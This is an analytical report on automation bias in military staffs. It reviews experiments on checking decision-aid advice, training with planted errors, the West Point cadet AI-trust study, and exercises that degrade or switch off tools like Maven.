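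These findings conflict less than they seem to with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey contributed to both. Experiencing an early failure reduced the bias but didn't prevent it, since two of the 44 students who had seen one still followed the false diagnosis. The Berlin results also support the review's conclusion about instructions, since 18 of 42 students went wrong soon after the experimenters had told them to check. The evidence for letting people experience a failure is better than the evidence for warning them about one. But for commission errors it consists mainly of 11 mistakes by students over a couple of hours, which is too little to predict how a military staff will behave months into a war.

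### Instructions and a second pair of eyes

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied instructions more closely for NASA. In *Automation*, she had students keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. An aid told them when to respond and how. Its messages were sometimes wrong and sometimes missing, but the students knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

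In her first experiment, 80 students worked either with the aid or without it. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students working alone. They also followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong instructions, even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 percent when it was 94. Students with the aid still handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for those without it, so taking the aid away would have made them worse overall.

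For the second experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students, who worked alone or in one of 48 pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

Neither the word on the screen nor telling people that they must verify had any effect. Teaching people about the errors did help, but they still obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, or more than two in five, compared with 3.84 among those who had received the usual briefing. The teaching did not reduce omission errors, where there is no instruction to question.

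The pairs did no better than people working alone on either kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) also reports this result. It weakens the case for relying on a second signature on a target file to catch what the first officer missed. The set-up may have put the pairs at a disadvantage, because only one member pressed the buttons while the other had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the gauges. However, officers in a headquarters usually have more than one job too.

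Pairs can do better than individuals when no machine gives them an answer. Gaissmaier (2015) reported that pairs of medical students diagnosed four of six cases correctly, while individuals diagnosed three. Simulations that took the better partner's answer did not reproduce the gain, so it seems to have come from working together. Pairs also took longer, at 4.5 minutes per diagnosis instead of 2.4. In another study of diagnosis, Kämmer (2017) combined the answers of people who had worked separately. Taking the most common answer among five of them raised accuracy by 22 percentage points over the average individual.

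A tool can spoil this advantage by giving both people the same wrong answer. Suppose each of two officers misses a quarter of errors. If their misses are independent, one error in sixteen gets past both. If the tool's label leads them to miss the same errors, the second officer catches nothing the first missed, and a quarter still get through. Real pairs will fall between these two rates. A headquarters could make the second check more useful by withholding both the label and the first officer's verdict until the second officer has written down what he sees.

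### Making people answer for their accuracy

People might check a tool's advice more if they expected to explain their decisions. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warned, with particular concern for military systems, that decision-support systems can weaken their users' sense of responsibility. Skitka's first experiment provides some evidence that this matters. The more strongly students felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, the more of its wrong instructions they obeyed, with a correlation of 0.66. This does not prove that the feeling caused the errors, because students who had obeyed the aid may have decided afterwards that it was responsible.

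In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students that they would have to account for their performance, and varied which aspect they would have to account for. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The effect of accountability in a headquarters therefore depends on what officers think they will have to explain. A commander who asks every morning how long each strike took, but never how many labels turned out to be wrong, is holding his staff accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

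The result was weaker with professionals. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised airliners in a flight simulator and made some of them accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

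Professionals may gain less from being held accountable because they already feel responsible. A student in a laboratory has little reason to care about a gauge until someone asks him to explain himself, whereas a pilot has spent years being responsible for passengers. Military officers are probably closer to the pilots. They know that an investigation may follow a bad strike, so a general reminder of their responsibility is unlikely to change much. In a regular review of a few decisions, including some that turned out well, officers would have to explain what they looked at and why they believed it. That is a more specific demand than a reminder, but neither experiment tested it.

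### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another method is to have the analyst write down what she thinks the clip shows before she sees the tool's label. If the two agree, she goes on, and if they differ, she has a reason to look again. This should help especially with looking without seeing, because she has to take something in from the clip to write an answer.

There is some evidence that making their own assessment before seeing an aid's advice helps people even when they are in a hurry. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (a later paper with the same main title as the one by Manzey and colleagues) reports two experiments on time pressure. The aid partly offset the harm that time pressure did to performance, but only if people saw its advice after making their own assessment. People using the aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone, so they must have rejected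 some good advice.

Deciding first could make that worse, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues saw signs of this in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing an AI tool's findings agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. A method that makes people disagree with both good and bad advice will catch some errors and introduce others. If the tool is right 499 times in 500, people have far more good advice to reject than bad.

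A headquarters can limit the damage by treating disagreement between an analyst and the tool as a reason to get more evidence. An analyst who sees a tractor where the tool reports a launcher could ask for a second image from another sensor, rather than simply overruling the tool or changing her answer.

Langer (2020) designed an experiment that a staff college could copy. Participants chose among job applicants in five rounds. One group saw a computer's ranking before reading the files, another saw it only after reading them, and a third got no ranking. Langer measured how well people did, whether they enjoyed the task, and whether they felt competent at it. The last two are worth measuring because officers will find ways to avoid a procedure they hate. A military version would replace the applicants with possible targets and would have to include some wrong rankings.

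Deciding first also takes time. If a staff receives 200 recommendations a week and each takes ten minutes to assess from scratch, assessing them all takes about 33 hours, close to one officer's working week. A busier headquarters could hide the tool's label on only a random tenth of its recommendations. For the staff with 200, this would take about three hours a week and keep people in practice at judging for themselves. But if the tool errs once in 500 outputs, the hidden tenth would contain a real error only about once in 25 weeks.

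Nor does the order of work help if the person and the tool depend on the same faulty source, such as an old map.

### Planting errors in a working staff

Airport baggage screeners almost never come across the threats they are looking for. So since about 2000, software in X-ray machines has projected pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. The screener sees a message that the threat was fictitious if he raises the alarm, or that he missed one if he lets the bag through. His supervisors can see how he does over time.

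Rarity alone makes people worse at searching. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Projected threats make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. The airport precedent shows that an organisation can plant errors during real work, on a large scale and for many years. The Berlin experiments are better evidence about scepticism towards a tool, since the classic airport screener searches the image himself and has no recommendation to accept or reject.

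In a military staff, a small cell outside the watch would plant the errors. It would have access to the tool's output and keep a log of every change. It might change a label, swap two weapons in a ranking, or move a reported unit to the wrong side of a river. The officers would know that errors were coming but not where or when.

The staff in the earlier example receives 200 recommendations a week from a tool that errs once in 500, so it meets a real error on average once every two and a half weeks. If the cell plants an error in one recommendation in 50, the staff meets four planted errors a week, or 40 in ten weeks. If it caught 30 of those, its detection rate would be 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 86 percent because the sample is small. Waiting for 40 real errors would take nearly two years, and the staff would never learn of some that it had missed.

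If people catch real errors as often as planted ones, about one real error gets past this staff every ten weeks. Given the interval, the rate could be anywhere from one every six weeks to one every eighteen. This estimate is for the staff as a whole and is almost no use for judging individuals. With ten officers, each has faced only about four planted errors, so an officer who missed two may just have been unlucky. Even for the whole staff, narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 290 planted errors, or well over a year at this rate.

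The detection rate depends on both how often people check and the chance (d) that a check catches the error, which the earlier rule for checking treated separately. The officer who opens one clip in twenty can catch no more than about 5 percent of the errors that only the clip would reveal, however good she is at spotting them. If the software also records which clips people open, the staff can tell whether they need to check more often or check better.

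This training depends on planted errors being about as hard to catch as real ones. If a planted error puts a tank in the middle of a lake, everyone will catch it and the staff will look better at checking than it is. The best material is the tool's own past mistakes, with new ones added as the staff finds them. If the collection never changed, officers would soon learn to recognise the errors in it. After 2003, Patriot crews had a similar problem when they practised on the known accidents.

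Planting errors in text written by a language model takes more care. The aid in Berlin gave one diagnosis at a time, and most of its diagnoses took two to four readings to verify. Even so, students did 97.6 percent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the most complicated. An intelligence summary, by contrast, might contain forty claims from a dozen reports. If each claim has a one-in-500 chance of being wrong, about one summary in 13 contains an error. The planting cell would therefore have to alter single claims and count errors by the claim. It would also have to keep the rest of the text consistent, or an officer could spot the clumsy edit without opening a source.

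Planting too many errors could lead officers to conclude that the tool is poor and reject good advice. With four planted errors a week and 0.4 real ones, the staff sees eleven times as many errors as the tool makes. Telling officers promptly which errors were planted should help, as should reporting the tool's real error rate separately. The cell should also avoid planting errors in output that isn't worth checking, such as a routine fuel forecast, because this would teach officers to waste time on it and take their attention from the strike list.

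The most serious danger is that someone acts on a planted error. An analyst might confirm a false rocket launcher, the tool might rank the weapons that could hit it, and a tired officer might order the strike from the same screen. Airports can hold the bag on the belt while the screener is told that the threat was planted. In a headquarters, the software must similarly reveal and withdraw a planted item as soon as the analyst confirms or rejects it, before it reaches the shared map, another staff or a weapon. A second barrier, separate from the software that plants the errors, should block any strike order attached to a planted item. If that barrier fails, it should block orders rather than let them through. An officer who knows which items are false should be on duty whenever there are any in the system.

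Missed detections need a stricter rule, because planting one in live work would mean hiding a real enemy vehicle from people whose lives may depend on seeing it. The cell should plant them only in recorded data, on a system with no connection to current operations. The same rule applies to false targets wherever a headquarters cannot guarantee the stop. Officers will usually know that a recorded session is practice, so their scores will show how well they can check when they expect a test, which may be much better than how well they check in routine work.

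## AI education for officers and the West Point experiment

Training with planted errors teaches officers about a tool they already use. AI education starts earlier, often before they have seen the tool they will use. It covers what a machine-learning system is, how engineers test one, and where such systems tend to go wrong. This knowledge is meant to help officers trust whatever software their headquarters later buys as much as its reliability warrants.

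### What states have promised

The main international commitment is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States developed. Its training clause, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, says states should train people who use military AI or approve its use well enough to understand what the systems can and cannot do, judge when to use them, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The Declaration is not legally binding. By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and nearly 60 had a year later. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports that the Biden administration had started to implement it before leaving office in January 2025.

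A UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons addressed the same problem in its provisional text of May 2025, which calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" but does not specify them. The group deals with weapons that act on their own rather than software that advises a staff.

The Declaration calls for people to understand the capabilities and limitations of "those systems", meaning the specific ones they use or approve. A general course can teach an officer that a detector trained on summer images may fail in snow, but she needs her own detector's test results to find out whether it has this weakness.

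The US Military Academy at West Point, which educates future Army officers, teaches AI to all cadets. The academy says they learn to work with AI tools responsibly, progressing from basic concepts to applied expertise. Even English majors learn about military technology, and the academy chose "The Human and the Machine" as its theme for the 2024–25 academic year.

### The experiment

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course to take a survey. The 236 who completed it received a bonus of 0.1 percent of the course's points. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same survey in 2022. To make the groups similar, they included only members of the public who were 25 or under and had attended university.

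Participants judged from an aircraft's wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. After they answered, a teammate usually offered a recommendation, and they could keep or change their answer. The survey described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

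Kahn and colleagues counted an automation-bias error when a participant switched to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it. They looked only at the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets made the error in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). After adjusting for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI, the researchers estimated error rates of 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

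The second pair of percentages is about twice the first, apparently because the denominators differ. Each participant did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved advice from an AI. That makes about 1,560 trials with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets, close to the published totals. The totals therefore seem to include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The adjusted estimates come from 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. If half the advice in the raw totals was wrong, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 chances (7.8 percent) and the public made 143 in about 796 (18.0 percent), almost the same as the adjusted rates. The larger figures are the right ones for a commander who wants to know how often people follow wrong advice, which is about one time in twelve for the cadets and more than one in six for the public.

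The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds with a thoroughly tested adviser and in 4.6 percent with one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The public switched at nearly the same rate for tested and untested advisers, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (These rates are about half those in the study's own summary statistics, which give 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, so the contrast between the groups is safer to use than the levels.)

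Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told. But the experimenters made the advice wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were basing their trust on the description rather than on the adviser's accuracy. In a headquarters, that description may come from the company that sells the tool. An officer would need to ask who tested the tool, on what data, and whether the test conditions resembled her own.

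### Discernment or stubbornness

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public under every condition. They might have been better at recognising wrong advice, or less willing to take any advice. Telling which requires looking at what they did when the AI was right.

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. These figures almost certainly do not measure aversion, because the researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it. Participants who had already identified the aircraft correctly had nothing to switch when the AI gave the same answer, and the counts suggest that they were recorded as rejecting correct advice. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials,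 the 229 cases of "aversion" make up 89 percent of those trials. The equivalent share for the public is 90 percent. In most of these cases the participant probably agreed with the AI, since it is hard to believe that nine people in ten rejected correct advice about a picture they could see.

A proper measure of aversion to AI advice would use only trials in which the participant was wrong and the AI was right, and count how often participants kept their wrong answers. Without it, the experiment can't show whether the cadets were more or less averse than the public. Calibrated trust includes accepting good advice, but a course that taught officers never to change their minds would still eliminate the error that Kahn and colleagues counted.

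The same feature of the design probably makes the cadets' advantage on wrong advice look smaller than it was. Wrong advice can lead people into an error only if they start with the right answer. The cadets were better at the task, so they probably started with more right answers, but they still changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

### Whether the education did it

The experiment did not test whether training caused the result, because it did not assign some cadets to study AI and others not to. Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot prove that training made the difference, but Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to training.

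The groups also differed in skill and possibly in effort. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, which is barely better than chance because there were only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a teammate said to be trained for the job, so accepting it isn't clearly a sign of giving it too much weight. The gap between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain it. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill and a poor measure of effort. A future officer whose course director has asked him to identify enemy aircraft may try harder than a member of a survey panel.

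The three years between the surveys also matter because chatbots became widespread in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a tail shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person is still a beginner with AI. That is reasonable for the task, but they also accept that some of the cadets' greater background in AI comes from exposure since 2022. Many students outside the Army had the same exposure.

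After the same statistical model accounted for who was a cadet, a person's background in AI did not predict how often they followed wrong advice. The estimated effect was close to zero and, if anything, people with more background followed wrong advice more often. If the cadets did better because they knew more about AI, the more knowledgeable people within each group should have done better too. Education could still explain the cadets' advantage, because the measure of knowledge was poor. It rested on two quiz questions, one of which asked for the names of the main types of machine learning. Or West Point may instil a habit of rechecking the evidence, which a quiz would not detect. Either way, a college can't assume that officers who score higher on an AI test will catch more errors.

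The experiment also covers only part of the problem. Participants could not make an omission error, because they could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The advice was wrong as often as it was right over the ten test rounds, so they never saw the long run of correct output that leads people to stop checking. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which may itself reduce automation bias, whereas an analyst using Maven normally sees the yellow box first. The participants were cadets, and Michael Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

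A college could easily run a fairer test by choosing half of a year group at random to take its AI course in the autumn and the rest in the spring, then testing everyone in between. If each person received one wrong recommendation and the course accounted for the entire difference between 18 and 8 percent, the college would need about 180 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. West Point's compulsory course is large enough for that. If AI education explained only half of the difference, the college would need about 820 people in each half, or several wrong recommendations per person. The test should also include correct advice that contradicts a person's wrong first answer, and some targets that the tool fails to report.

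### A little knowledge

A short course might make officers rely on AI more without making them better judges of it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, the larger group from which the 702 came. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who knew a little would trust it too much, and those who knew a lot would come closer to the right level of trust.

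The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining factual knowledge, familiarity, and experience programming and using AI. The estimated chance that someone would change an answer after hearing from the AI was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to 25 percent in the middle, and fell to 16 percent at the top. The rise was largest for familiarity alone, from 19 to 29 percent. Familiarity meant things like having heard about AI from friends or following it in the news, and an awareness briefing might add little more than that.

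These figures combine switches to right advice and to wrong advice, so they show how much people relied on the AI, and the rise from 20 to 25 percent could include some well-judged changes of mind. The fall at the highest scores is also less certain. The published equation gives 16 percent only for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics was 0.86. At that score, the equation gives about 19 percent, roughly the same as for people with no background. Very few people scored near the top. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

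Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets start further along this curve, closer to calibrated trust. It depends on where the curve turns. In the plain averages, reliance peaked at a score of around 0.2, and the cadets' average of 0.41 would put them well past the peak. In the fitted equation, the peak is at about 0.42, which would put the cadets almost exactly on top of it. (The two studies also weighted the parts of the score differently, so the comparison is loose.)

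Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing knowledge of AI and did not teach them anything. People who follow AI news differ in many ways from people who have never heard of AI, so the curve can't predict how a half-day course would affect a captain. It is still a reason to test such a course before sending every captain on it.

### What officers trust, and what they refuse

More senior officers already have firm views on when to trust AI. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the schools from which the services draw their future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a major power and said how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its precision, autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused and the rules governing it. On a scale from 0 to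 1, trust averaged 0.59 for the least precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. It averaged 0.47 for those that killed the most civilians.

Calibration requires trust to rise with a tool's precision. But international regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, nearly as much as the step from the lowest precision to the highest, even though being covered by a treaty doesn't make a tool more accurate. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Nobody should trust a tool completely, but how much they trust it should depend on how good it is.

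The study measured what officers said about imaginary systems, and Lushenko notes that it did not reproduce the fatigue and anxiety of a crisis. The sample was also small. Lushenko describes it in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* as a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers. A month later, he put the same questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which prepares students across the United States to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission. So the caution of the West Point cadets may not be typical of young Americans in uniform. However, the West Point and ROTC studies measured different things, and a cadet who says he would accept an inaccurate system might still notice when it is wrong about an aircraft.

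Research on targeting suggests that refusing good advice may be as common a problem as accepting bad advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting tool. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike would cause much collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from a decision-support tool, and Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise concluded from realistic simulations that people don't always take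 account of a decision aid's data.

Preferring a human source is aversion only if the tool is at least as good as the human. An officer who has worked with an intelligence section for a year and knows its record has a reason to believe it over a new system. In the Israeli research, more detailed information removed the difference between the two sources, which helps if the tool's recommendations are sound. It would show better calibration only if people approved more of the justified strikes and fewer of the mistaken ones, not just more strikes overall. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people with little background in AI. AI education could plausibly help, because an officer needs some idea of what an explanation leaves out before she can use it as a check.

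### The institution around the officer

The Israeli results seem to conflict with early reports from Gaza that operators spent only seconds on each person the Lavender system marked as a suspected combatant. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, educating operators better would have changed little, because their commanders had already decided how much doubt to tolerate. The Army's guidance for Patriot before 2003, which made automatic engagement the default, had a similar effect on its crews. An officer with no bias of her own can still rely too much on a tool if she follows standing procedures that place more trust in it than its accuracy warrants.

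In an article on decisions to use military force, Yee-Kuang Heng therefore treats AI literacy as one of three linked safeguards. The others are people who challenge the assumptions behind a decision, and institutions that can catch a mistake, with audit trails, links between agencies and intelligence-sharing with partners. In their 2024 report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues similarly recommend combining training with changes to design and procedure. Both works are arguments about what should help, and neither is a trial comparing educated officers in an ordinary headquarters with those in a reformed one.

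People who challenge a decision will add little if they all depend on the same aid, as with Skitka's pairs. An officer assigned to challenge decisions needs her own access to the imagery and reports, time to read them, and a commander who will hold a strike while she does. Agreement from an allied staff likewise counts for more if that staff worked from different sources.

Audit trails could also improve the education. A headquarters that records every recommendation, what the staff checked and what later proved true can work out how often its tool is wrong in particular conditions, such as in towns, at night or after a software update. A general AI course cannot supply those error rates. With them, an instructor can show a new watch officer last month's mistakes in her own sector and tell her which labels to check first.

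## Exercises with the tool degraded or switched off

Watch officers must be able to keep working when a tool stops, even if they already know where it tends to go wrong. Armed forces prepare for this with degraded-mode exercises, which impair or remove the tool, its data or its network in very different ways.

### What the exercise director can take away

The officer directing the exercise can cut the network, which freezes the map and stops messages, or jam satellite navigation, which leaves the computers running but takes away the positions of guns and vehicles. An umpire can also declare a command post destroyed. Everyone in it then drops out and another headquarters has to take over the fight, so this tests succession more than manual skill.

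The director can also leave everything running and degrade the data. The mildest way is to delay it. According to Breaking Defense (2026), logistics reports can be 18 to 24 hours old and inaccurate by the time they reach a corps, so holding back the supply feed for a day reproduces conditions a corps staff may already face. The director can go further by showing units in false positions on the map or cutting one feed without warning.

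Finally, the exercise director can remove only the AI functions. The map, the video and the chat still work, but no yellow boxes appear and no list ranks the weapons. Of the visible failures, this one best isolates dependence on the tool, because the staff loses nothing else. After a network cut, it is hard to tell whether a staff is slow because it can't find targets without the tool or because it can't talk to anyone.

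A jammed satellite navigation receiver usually loses its position, while one that picks up a false signal can show a wrong position without warning. *How Does a Modern Field Artillery Cannon Battalion Operate* (Leinberger, 2017), a thesis at the US Army's staff college, reports that Russian forces in Ukraine could both jam receivers and send false signals.

### One outage, step by step

Suppose a brigade staff is two days into an exercise with a tool like Maven when, at 02:10, a small control cell cuts the link, following a schedule of planned failures. In a real exercise, the opposing force may cause the failure instead. At the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where the Army trains its infantry brigades, both the opposing force and the observers who coach the visiting unit can interfere with GPS, according to another staff-college thesis, *Do the U.S. Field Artillery's Current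 Doctrine, Training, and Leadership/Education Domains* (Blackman, 2020).

If the exercise director announces when the tool will fail, the staff will have its paper maps ready, and the exercise will test only whether the manual method works. Saying only that failures will come at some point that week also tests whether the staff recognises one.

Soldiers can be surprisingly poor at recognising that a tool has degraded. A brigade's screens may keep showing the last known positions, and a sergeant may restart her laptop because she thinks the problem is at her end. Blackman found that artillery units at the training centre detected GPS interference about 31 percent of the time. They reported about a quarter of the cases they detected, so higher headquarters heard about only 7 percent of all cases. One battery lost GPS on all its howitzers and spent about half an hour on the problem instead of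 setting up by hand. Its soldiers knew that something was broken, but they apparently didn't realise that the problem would persist and that they should stop trying to fix it.

Somebody then has to order the switch. If nobody has named that person beforehand, the technicians will keep asking for five more minutes. Switching also has a price, since the staff must change over to paper and later reconcile its paper records with the tool. Let r be the number of target files the staff completes in an hour with the tool, m the number it completes by hand, s the hours it takes to change over, and q the hours it spends reconciling afterwards. Over an outage of T hours, switching yields m × (T − s) files and costs r × q files on return, so it pays when

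T > s + (r / m) × q.

Suppose a staff completes 20 files an hour with the tool and four by hand, and needs half an hour to change over and a quarter of an hour to reconcile its records afterwards. It will complete more files by switching only if the outage lasts longer than an hour and three quarters. For work that can wait, the staff may do better to wait out a short outage. Urgent work should move to the manual method at once, because a call for artillery fire may be worthless after ten minutes. Nobody knows at the start of an outage how long it will last, so the brigade needs a rule in advance, for instance that urgent missions move to voice radio immediately and everything else follows after 20 minutes.

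The staff now works from map boards and radio until the link returns at 05:00. Exercise planners most easily neglect this return, which can be dangerous. Leinberger describes a 2015 live-fire exercise of the 82nd Airborne Division in which an artillery unit lost its digital link, received a fire mission by voice and fired it. The same mission was still waiting in the artillery computer, and when the link came back, the mission reached the battalion's fire direction centre, the team that works out how to aim the guns. The team did not notice that the target number was a duplicate, and the unit fired the mission again. The outage had ended in a silent error, because the computer was working normally but passed on a target that the guns had already engaged.

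Software can make it easier to return to normal operation after an outage. *Sustaining the Fight in the Dark*, an EIN Presswire press release, reports that Army mechanics in an April 2026 exercise kept processing work orders offline during network outages, and that their maintenance program synchronised the records automatically afterwards. That program manages spare parts rather than advising commanders, and a duplicate fire mission would do more harm than a duplicate parts order. Someone still needs to check the records after they synchronise.

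To score the night's exercise, the control cell should record when at least four events happened: the link failed, somebody recognised the failure, somebody ordered the switch, and the staff produced its first usable result by hand. It should also compare the paper map with the true positions, which the director knows, and count the misplaced units. A staff that keeps up its tempo with a map full of mistakes fails. After the link returns, the cell counts the duplicates and contradictions that the staff missed. These measurements mean little without a baseline from an ordinary night with the tool running. If the same staff misplaces as many units then, the paper map isn't the cause of the errors.

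### What armed forces have practised

The best-documented change is the US Army Field Artillery School's return to manual gunnery, which affects teaching as much as exercises. According to Sheftick (2019), in *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'*, the school began to cut back on manual gunnery about a decade earlier because its computer system was much faster and had become good enough to use in all situations. Then electronic warfare shut down systems in Crimea and Ukraine, and cyberattacks disabled automation at civilian companies. By 2019 the school was putting manual methods back into every course, from those for new soldiers to those for colonels about to take command. Students of fire control start with maps and the mathematics of aiming, and move to the computer only when instructors think they understand the basics. In field exercises they practise switching between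 manual methods and the computer.

By Blackman's count, new lieutenants spent about 160 hours on manual gunnery and related skills, or 28 percent of their artillery instruction before the final exercise. Captains, in their own course, spent 32 hours out of 869. Blackman finds the lower figure reasonable because the captains are reviewing what they learned as lieutenants. But captains command batteries, and he saw battery leaders refuse to fire howitzers by hand. One battery wanted to leave a gun out of a live-fire exercise because its digital system lacked a cable. The gun fired after the observers gave its crew several classes.

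Staff exercises have often been less demanding. In December 2019 the headquarters of the 301st Maneuver Enhancement Brigade, an Army Reserve unit, held a command-post exercise that used slides, email and cloud services. Wang (2019) reports in *'Old-school way' in a high-tech environment* that a senior sergeant had his junior soldiers keep paper maps and logbooks alongside the computers in case the power or network failed. The soldiers got useful practice in keeping a fallback ready, but Wang mentions no actual failure, so the exercise did not test whether the staff could run on it.

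A Marine Corps exercise the month before was much harsher. *A New COC* (Marine Corps Gazette, 2020), by four officers of the 3rd Battalion, 8th Marines, describes how enemy rocket artillery took only hours to destroy a sister battalion's command post, which had large tents, towed generators and dozens of computers. The officers' own battalion fought on for two weeks with map boards hung on vehicles and no staff computers except a text-messaging system over radio. The officers concluded that working this way had made them more effective.

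The battalion that gave up computers survived, but it differed in other ways too. Its command post was small, sat under a camouflage net away from the main road and could move in ten minutes, and a second command post with equal authority was elsewhere. An enemy pilot would have had trouble spotting it even if every officer had been using a laptop. The exercise supports using small, duplicated command posts, but it doesn't show that paper led to better decisions, because nobody compared the decisions of the two staffs.

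In Steel Knight 20, a 1st Marine Division exercise, a specialist office on the division's own side jammed various frequencies at different times to see whether radio operators could detect the attack and switch to another type of signal without slowing operations (Marine Corps Gazette, 2020). The office also tested how the division staff responded. The test was well chosen because it scored recognition separately from recovery, but the article gives no detection rate. The jamming followed a script, and a scripted jammer doesn't follow an operator to a new frequency. The article, whose two writers helped run the division's communications, asks for a real adversary force next time. The operators were also switching from one digital link to another, so the staff didn't have to work without its software.

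An Air National Guard unit worked entirely without digital systems to simulate a cyberattack. Task & Purpose's *This National Guard unit went completely analog to simulate a cyber attack* reports two limits. The rest of the base did not take part, so the unit worked in what one officer called an "exercise bubble". Air traffic controllers also still had to watch for civilian aircraft, because nobody was willing to give that up to make the exercise more realistic.

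### The missing exercise with Maven

The Army's exercises in 2026 used far more elaborate interference. At Ivy Mass, in Colorado in April and May, the 4th Infantry Division tested the Army's new command network. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a red cell, a team playing the enemy, attacked the network with jamming, cyber, space and GPS threats together, the first time the Army had done this while units were manoeuvring with it. The general in charge of the assessment said that many of the soldiers had never faced electronic warfare on such a scale. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* reports that engineers also used an emulator to create the effects of electronic attack inside the network, which lets a director degrade a link without transmitting real interference. The U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* describes another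 experiment in July, in which more than 100 assessors recorded results while the network operated under simulated threat.

The Army has the equipment and the observers to measure how a staff copes, but these events largely tested a network that the Army was considering buying more of. An assessor could record that a radio link failed after four minutes and learn nothing about the officer who was relying on it.

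No publicly documented exercise from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made a staff work without Maven or switched off only its AI functions. The closest case is Ivy Sting, a series of exercises in which Maven fused data and sped up fire missions. According to DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time*, engineers there worked on ways for lower units to reach Maven's data over degraded links. This makes an outage less likely but doesn't prepare a staff for one. Units may have practised without Maven without reporting it publicly.

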